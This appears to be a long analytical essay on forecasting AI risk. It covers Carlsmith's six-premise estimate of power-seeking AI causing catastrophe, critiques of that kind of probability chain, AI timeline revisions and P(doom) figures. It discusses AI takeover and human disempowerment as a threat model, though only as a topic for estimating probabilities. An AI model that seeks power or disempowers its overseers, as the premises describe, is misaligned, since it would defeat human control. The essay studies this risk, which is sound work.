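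Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40% because a system doesn't need perfect objectives to be safe, as long as it behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and because he expected testing to catch many problems beforehand. He gave disempowerment 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from people losing control of the world.

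Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the answer a lot. Six premises multiply to 26% if each is 80% likely, and to 53% if each is 90% likely. When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note includes no reason for the change and no new figures for the premises. Doubling the probability of the alignment-difficulty premise to 80% would be enough to produce the rise, and so would raising each of the first five premises by between 6 and 12 points. The first would be a change of mind about a single technical problem and the second a general increase in worry, and a reader can't tell which is closer to the truth.

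### What the reviewers and superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy invited people to review a draft, and Carlsmith collected their answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In 2022 Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, gave the premises to 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They began alone. Later they discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their answers in a final round in May 2023. These are the medians, with ranges in brackets:

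| Premise | Carlsmith | 12 invited reviewers | 21 superforecasters, working alone | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% (10% to over 99%) | 68% (5% to 92%) | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% (20% to 90%) | 85% (20% to 100%) | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% (0.1% to 80%) | 50% (5% to 100%) | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 65% (10% to 95%) | 30% (0.001% to 100%) | 25% |
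| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% (under 1% to 95%) | 14% (0% to 70%) | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% (under 0.1% to 98%) | 77% (0.1% to 100%) | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 3% (0.00002% to over 77%) | 0.3% (0% to 15%) | 1% |

A few people skipped a premise or gave an unclear answer, so some of these medians are based on fewer answers. The bottom row leaves out one superforecaster, who put the overall risk at "20% or around 0%".

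The superforecasters' total was low even though they thought Carlsmith's first three premises were more likely to hold than he did. Their final medians give a 42% chance that dangerous systems will be feasible, tempting and easier to build than safe ones, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If those premises hold, Carlsmith's numbers give a 25% chance of catastrophe, and theirs give 0.5%. The biggest gap is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of control. Arguments about how people respond to AI disasters would probably do more to change either side's mind than arguments about how fast AI is improving.

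People can also reach the same total for opposite reasons, so comparing only their totals can hide their disagreement. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both ended at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would do enormous damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. If someone built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

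The medians in the table don't multiply to the totals below them. The reviewers' medians multiply to about 9%, but the median reviewer's total was 3%. Most reviewers with low totals were very doubtful about one or two premises, but not the same ones, so the median for each premise reflects little of that doubt. The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2%, below the 1% they gave overall. Multiplying a group's median answers could therefore produce a figure that few of its members believed.

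In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reports lowering his estimate slightly in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions decades away. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people putting the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that conservation of expected evidence required him to move a little, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate. The principle doesn't determine how far he should have moved, and Carlsmith admits that he hadn't written down in advance what he expected them to say.

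### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection is that multiplying probabilities across many steps produces numbers that are too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

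Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They forget that an outcome can happen in other ways. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so each added stage lowers the overall estimate.

An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a candidate in a six-stage selection process is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the process begins, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying six of those chances gives 1.6%. But a candidate who has passed a few stages is almost certainly strong, and so is likely to pass the rest. The true chance of passing all six is about 27%, nearly all of it from the case where the candidate is strong. The product rule also gives 27% if the probability for each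 stage is conditional on passing the earlier ones.

One superforecaster seems to have given the overall chance of each of Carlsmith's premises instead of its chance given the ones before. The last three answers were 7%, 5% and 6%, and the overall estimate was 5%, but multiplying all six answers gives 0.007%, about 700 times lower. Another superforecaster put the total at 15%, although the answers multiply to 0.4%. More than half of the 21 superforecasters gave a total that matches the product of their answers, so their totals aren't a separate check on those answers.

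Some of the invited reviewers also noticed a gap between the product of their answers and their overall sense of the risk. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, was surprised that his six answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the long chain of steps had biased him downwards, and Carlsmith replied that he was open to it too. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiplied to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

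These gaps show that the method affects the answer, but they don't show which answer is better. Psychologists have long known that people overestimate how plausible a detailed story is because they don't allow for how many things must all be true. Garfinkel's guess of a couple of percent may have been this kind of mistake, and the chain may have corrected it.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, used a shorter chain of three premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He assigned them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and said that even this seemed a bit low. Carlsmith had assigned the same premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, as in his six-step version. So the number of steps explains little of the difference between their estimates. Carlsmith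 concedes that his short version is a weak test of his consistency, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

In his review of Carlsmith's report, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that asking how to avoid a catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state in which one is very unlikely, may have led Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers to estimates that are too low. The 2023 project involved a similar dispute over whether catastrophe or survival is the default.

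Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warned that people might treat the premises as less connected than they are, and he raised his estimate "by a percentage point or two" for routes to catastrophe that don't fit all six premises. But he also noted that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Readers who replied to Yudkowsky complained that the label makes it easy to dismiss a calculation without finding an error in it. One of Yudkowsky's targets was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors will be able to revive people frozen after death, but several readers could not see that Kaufman had made the mistakes on the list.

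The fallacy also complicates the case for training people to be less confident. The calibration course imagined earlier teaches people to replace their odds with the square root of those odds. Someone who directly estimates the risk of catastrophe at 5% would raise that estimate to 19% after the course. If Carlsmith applied the same rule to each of his six premises, his overall estimate would fall to 3.6%. The course would make the first person much more worried and Carlsmith less worried, purely because they set out the question differently.

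### Vague concepts and shared mistakes

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, has a different worry about long arguments. He thinks their concepts may not be solid enough to support several steps of reasoning, especially about events decades away. He compares them to the economic case for taxing land, which seems airtight because nobody can make less land to avoid the tax. The difficulty is in working out what a piece of land would be worth without its owner's improvements. He is mainly criticizing people who put the risk at about 80%, and his own estimate of about 10% is higher than Carlsmith's original one.

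The reviews contain several signs of this problem. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. Soares said he would use his own idea of a dangerous AI system because Carlsmith's didn't quite match it. Garfinkel and Carlsmith discussed whether a Go-playing program "plans" if it picks its moves without searching ahead, and Garfinkel concluded that they still hadn't understood each other. The superforecasters' 40% on the last premise may not be a forecast, since Carlsmith thinks that whether an AI takeover would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave that premise 50%, partly because the systems' values might be better than ours.

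Sempere suggests asking how likely the model is to be roughly right, and what the risk would be if it isn't. Someone might give Carlsmith's framework a 50% chance of being sound and accept a 5% risk if it is. If they put the risk at 1% if the framework is unsound, their overall estimate is 3%, but if they put it at 10%, their overall estimate is 7.5%. Doubt about the concepts can therefore raise the estimate as well as lower it.

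Everyone who estimates the same six steps inherits any mistake in how Carlsmith defined them, so their answers are not independent. His numbers may have influenced them too. Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and damage (80%, 40% and 65%). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, avoided this influence by choosing his numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. His agreement with Carlsmith is more impressive than Aschenbrenner's, but he still used Carlsmith's premises and belongs to the same field.

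Carlsmith says he discusses these questions mostly with friends and colleagues, whom he calls "heavily selected" for concern about the topic. Sempere makes a similar point about the arguments. People who find the danger plausible may spend years developing the case for it, but those who find it silly work on something else, so the best case against it may never get written.

### Whether splitting a question improves forecasts

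Good Judgment recommends decomposition and was still presenting it as part of a superforecaster's toolbox in July 2025. One of Yudkowsky's readers quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, who recalled that the top forecasters used it "all the time". But Karvetski and his co-authors found it in too few of the tournament's written explanations to test whether it helped.

Few experiments have tested whether splitting a question into parts improves forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how little research they found. In one of the few controlled studies, people forecast a series of figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. The reviewers warned that splitting a question can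 reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when making many estimates tires people out. Both conditions plausibly apply to Carlsmith's premises, since there are several to estimate and few people have any experience judging, for example, how likely a trillion-dollar AI disaster is to become permanent.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which students did better with another kind of splitting. For 32 general-knowledge questions, they judged how likely an answer was if some related event was true and if it was false, and the researchers combined the two judgments. These combined estimates were more accurate and more consistent than direct ones. For example, someone might give a new law a 70% chance of passing if the government wins an election and 20% if it loses. If the government has a 60% chance of winning, the law's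 chance is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. This average always lies between 20% and 70%, so the method can't push an estimate towards zero as multiplying a long chain of steps can.

In April 2019, for *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people in Spain whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament. Participants first gave a direct probability for each event. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to act, and how likely it actually was. The researchers combined those two estimates using four formulas.

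Three of the formulas produced better Brier scores than the direct forecasts. The fourth did worse because it was based on the assumption that people always act when their chance of success is high enough, so nearly all its predictions were 0% or 100%. The successful formulas seemed to help the weakest forecasters but harm the best ones.

This is weaker support for decomposition than it seems. One of the three successful formulas can only give answers between 27% and 73%, whatever the inputs. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a flat 50% would have. The participants were poor forecasters on these questions, so moving their direct answers towards 50% might have helped as much, but Gomez and colleagues didn't make that comparison. Luck also had a large influence on the scores because there were only three events.

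Most people in the experiment gave the same direct probability after the exercise as before it, but the forecasts that did change improved by about 0.05 on average. Thinking through the parts may have helped these people even without a formula. Some may also have become more accurate just by taking a second look.

None of these studies tested Carlsmith's method of multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. The forum post suggests testing it by having four forecasters make about 70 forecasts in total, some directly and some by multiplying steps, in less than six hours. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which one AI agent splits a question into as many as five parts and other agents forecast the parts without seeing the original question. This safeguard prevents forecasters from adjusting their answers to reach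 a total they already believe.

Even a good result on questions that resolve within months would leave most of Carlsmith's numbers unscored. We may learn whether the timelines premise is true well before 2070, though he says he didn't word his premises precisely enough for a prediction market. The later premises are harder to score because each can be tested only if all the earlier ones come true. If AI systems never cause a trillion dollars of damage, we won't learn whether 40% or 5% was the better estimate of the chance that such damage would lead to permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most on this premise.

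## Published AI timelines and their revisions

Forecasts of when people will be able to build powerful AI, known as timelines, can prove right or wrong within a few years, unlike most of Carlsmith's probabilities. Some people who publish timelines also predict what AI systems will do in the next few months, and readers can check those predictions sooner.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published their AI timelines repeatedly since April 2025. They define their milestones well and explain most of their revisions. Kokotajlo put the risk of catastrophe at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Lifland thought the report's structure led people to low estimates.

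### A scenario and the probabilities behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly everything) during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) modeled when AI would outperform the best human coders, the step that sets off the rest of the *AI 2027* scenario.

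The title led many readers to think the authors expected superintelligence in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year (the mode), but the date by which they gave even odds (the median) was later. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the other 48% spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 25%, and the median is 2029.

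Lifland recalled in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the AI 2027 scenario roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that they kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". His own median and those of other co-authors fell in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and he suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

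Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about modes and medians to the *AI 2027* scenario in November 2025. Two months later they published another correction, because news stories had treated their later dates as a retreat from a confident prediction. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises that correction. Although the forecasters had stated their probabilities in writing, much of the audience still remembered the scenario's title.

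### Three revisions later, then three sooner

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. These are the main revisions that he and his colleagues have published:

| Published | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI progress feeding on itself (an "intelligence explosion") | Kokotajlo's median moves from 2027 to 2028 |
| May 2025 | AI that outperforms the best coders | Lifland's forecast moves somewhat later |
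| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | A new model gives a date 3 to 5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | Dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers | Kokotajlo moves from even odds before 2029 to "likely" in 2027, and his co-authors agree |

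Lifland made the May 2025 change after readers gave him feedback on the model. A critic later showed that a graph the team had circulated didn't represent the model's typical results. The team agreed, dropped one of its arguments for expecting progress to accelerate, and awarded the critic $500. Readers couldn't have found these mistakes if the team had only said that powerful AI was coming soon.

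The December change was larger and depended heavily on one assumption. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) assumes a much smaller speedup in AI research from AI systems that cannot yet do all the coding themselves.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that speed, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take 51. The takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would therefore run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

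The 65% depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories before averaging them. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the speed-up of research by AI, which drives the whole scenario, progress had reached only 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken their forecast. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace closer to 75%.

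The forecast dates had already begun to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation more than a year earlier. The news site AI Productivity gives the figures for Lifland's similar revision in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

Until then, the project's model had relied on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Time horizons are easy to extrapolate, but the result depends on the growth rate. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated that AI would need four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time if time horizons kept doubling every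 170 days, or two years if they doubled every 85 days.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed two deeper problems. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. So they added a method based on how much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. They assume the excess over normal speed doubles at a steady rate, so a speed-up of 1.4 times would grow to 1.8 and then 2.6. The new evidence moved their dates only slightly, but they said it made them more confident.

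### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, they made their largest move towards earlier dates. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. It said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration.

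In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario in February was now ahead of it, and the assumption that had pushed the dates back in December looked wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

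One of their methods is a true Bayesian calculation, which is rare in arguments about AI. Their model generates many possible histories of AI progress. They kept only those in which AI was speeding up research by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for reaching the milestone in those histories was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the histories they had kept.

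Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This makes the calculation fragile, because the surviving histories come from the extreme end of the model's range, and evidence this surprising is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which rely less on the model, gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028.

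METR's estimate is also uncertain, but keeping only histories near 1.7 treats it as a fact. A forecaster might believe there was a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, and that METR was ten times more likely to report one if it was real than if it was not. Bayes' rule would then raise that chance to 29%, so the true speed-up would still probably be smaller than reported. There was good reason not to trust the model's 4% that far, but the example shows that the revision came mostly from giving up on the old model rather than from applying Bayes' rule.

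Tadepalli (2026) had explained and largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew uncomfortable with how far people were taking them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that the findings concern the automation of AI research and do not show how quickly automated researchers could then build AI that outperforms experts in every other field. Many people with long timelines think this second step will be slow because it requires data from outside AI research. If someone gives the second step only a 10% chance of following in the same year, raising their chance of automated AI research in 2027 from 20% to 70% would raise their chance of all-round superhuman AI that year from 2% to 7%.

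Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the revisions were in the right direction but late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he wrote that many of the revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", and asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what AI companies were already saying about their own progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that others are now overreacting.

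His question tests consistency. Anyone who expected METR's finding should already have allowed for it and had no reason to change their timelines much. The AI Futures Project's published 4% shows that it had not expected the finding, at least as far as its model goes, though Mowshowitz can still argue that it should have. Most people who changed their minds in November had written nothing down, so nobody can tell whether they were surprised or had been ignoring what they knew.

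### When repeated revision reveals a bias

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith suspected himself of a similar failure. Someone who discounts a danger until they see it will repeatedly revise their estimate in the same direction, each time in response to news they had expected.

The rule on expected credence applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as "AI will automate coding by the end of 2030". Under this rule, a probability of 10% has at most a one-in-four chance of rising to 40%, so one such rise is weak evidence of bias. If the same forecaster's probabilities rose that far on ten unrelated questions, chance would be a poor explanation. Ten people raising their estimates after the same METR report would be much weaker evidence of bias, since they would all be reacting to the same surprise.

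Median dates are harder to interpret because they can move later predictably even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI will automate coding. At the start of 2025, their median is in mid-2031. If a year passes without automation, their median moves to mid-2032, and it moves another year later each year until automation happens. Over that first year, their probability of automation by the end of 2030 falls from 47% to 41%. They were 90% sure in advance that it would fall, but this was balanced by a 10% chance that it would rise to 100%.

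A consistent person who allows for an unlikely stall in progress can also find their predicted dates moving steadily closer as each year passes without one, much as the risk rises for the passenger in the boat.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later three times and then earlier three times, so its record shows no steady drift in either direction. If each move were a coin toss, six tosses would change direction no more than once about 19% of the time, so two runs of three are not unusual. The moves also concern different milestones and sometimes different people. Some of the swings were large. The December model moved the forecast date for the automation of coding later by years, and within eleven months the same group expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. Large swings can come from overreacting to each new result or from real news about a fast-growing quantity, where a small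 change in the growth rate moves the date by years.

### Other forecasters, other milestones

Sentinel, a group of skilled forecasters who scan the news for early signs of global catastrophes, also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in November in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. A group's single date can hide wide disagreement among its members. Even on a question due to close within months, whether Nvidia would get permission to sell its Blackwell chips directly to China before May 2026, Sentinel members' forecasts ranged from 20% to 50%, with an average of 34%.

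Much later dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would reach a broad milestone before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Here are the forecasts side by side:

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Date |
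|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that a company would prefer to its entire human AI research staff | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Reported November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
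| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. Combining the experts' median views gives a 20% chance by 2039 (80% of 25%), a 40% chance by 2050, and even odds only by the late 2050s.

The panel's milestone also requires that the system be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Most panellists must also agree that it exists, so people are partly forecasting one another's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported an earlier question of this type until outside critics explained the error, and its *Introducing LEAP* includes a correction.

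These differences account for some, but not most, of the gap of more than twenty years. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would easily outperform a 90th-percentile accountant, and the AI Futures forecasts put the chance of such a system before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The survey's timing explains some more of the gap, because panellists answered months before METR's findings. On the evidence so far, the two groups also disagree about the pace of AI progress itself.

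Panellists have also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On the survey's scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier studies, months of argument had not brought the two sides together on AI risk. News may therefore narrow such disagreements more than discussion does, although this question was about how important AI will be, not how dangerous.

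### How the forecasts have scored

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and takes part in the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. In Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he reports these forecasts, his own among them:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
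| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, annualised, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, annualised, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

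The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a million-dollar reward) in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and his forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up.

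*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast would score a respectable 0.16, but only because its deadline is distant. An expert who had spread the 60% evenly over the years would have given about 5% to its happening by September 2026, which would have scored much worse.

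The errors went in both directions. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 looks too high, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures for 2025. In January 2026, Lifland invited readers of the AI Futures Project's blog to forecast the year's benchmark scores, revenues, research speed-up and public opinion. He will be able to score their forecasts in a few weeks.

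Experienced forecasters still underestimated AI progress. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 forecasts of AI benchmarks. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

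Even then, both groups were too cautious. On 20 April 2026, the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected this to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the median expert expected 3.4, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time would have given 4.2 hours, and Todd had forecast six. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

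Missing in the same direction in 2022, 2025 and 2026 looks more like bias than the AI Futures Project's revisions do. Todd offers a sympathetic explanation for the 2025 misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, and he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new. A sensible Bayesian might do the same, but those forecasts will be too low on every measure if the faster trend continues. He also failed to see that, on the curve these tests follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. The excuse is weaker for forecasters who were still predicting a slowdown in spring 2026.

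Todd could make that correction because written forecasts let him compare his numbers with the results and work out why they were low. But the forecasts don't show that people who use Bayesian vocabulary predicted these events better than others did. Todd is fluent in it, and so are the AI Futures forecasters, who were among the more accurate in 2025 but still gave METR's finding a probability of less than 4%. Superforecasters practise many of the habits associated with Bayesian vocabulary, and they did worse than AI experts.

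According to Todd, the heads of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts, though they were slightly too optimistic. By his account, a listener who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would arrive in six to 18 would have done well. That standard is generous, since it accepts a date up to three times as far off as the one they gave. They could also see their companies' unreleased models, an advantage that has nothing to do with how anyone reasons about probability.

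## P(doom) in public argument

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It now gets more public attention than any other AI forecast, but readers cannot check it within a few years, as they can most forecasts of AI progress. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), the term began as an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023.

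### One label for several questions

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Hubinger named an event and a period, but many people who give a P(doom) don't. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, lists other figures. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, gave no number but called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Scribner points out that by doom some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

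One person's P(doom) can vary widely with the definition of "doom". In *My views on "doom"* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put 22% on AI taking over, 20% on most humans dying within ten years of someone building powerful AI, and 46% on humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. A week later, a headline in *The Independent* gave a single figure, a 50% chance of "doom".

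Dates matter as much. Suppose two people both say 10%, one about the next ten years and the other about the period to 2100. If the danger is the same every year, the first person's figure implies a 54% chance by 2100, and the second person's implies a 1.4% chance in the next ten years. Even careful readers can lose track of the dates. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's sentence correctly but then restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". A 10% risk spread evenly over Hubinger's decade would be only 4% or 5% by the end of 2030.

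Some people also hold two estimates at once. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that he put the risk above 50% based on his own reading of the arguments, but lowered it to 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions. Anyone who averages his 10–20% with their estimates counts their opinions twice. Hinton gave the same range on CNN in August 2026, and Scribner quotes him as warning that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

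### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

If Hinton is right, governments should be wary of acting on these guesses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't mind academics or companies using such probabilities, but they argue that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that it can't do so if its forecasters can't explain their figures. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

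One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and different sensible choices of "similar" might change the answer by a fifth. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

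Another way to get the figure is to work it out from theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, even though nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilisation. They have seen thousands of small impacts, they know how frequency falls as size increases, and they can calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

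That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's good record on one subject is no reason to trust their forecasts on a very different one. For example, nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

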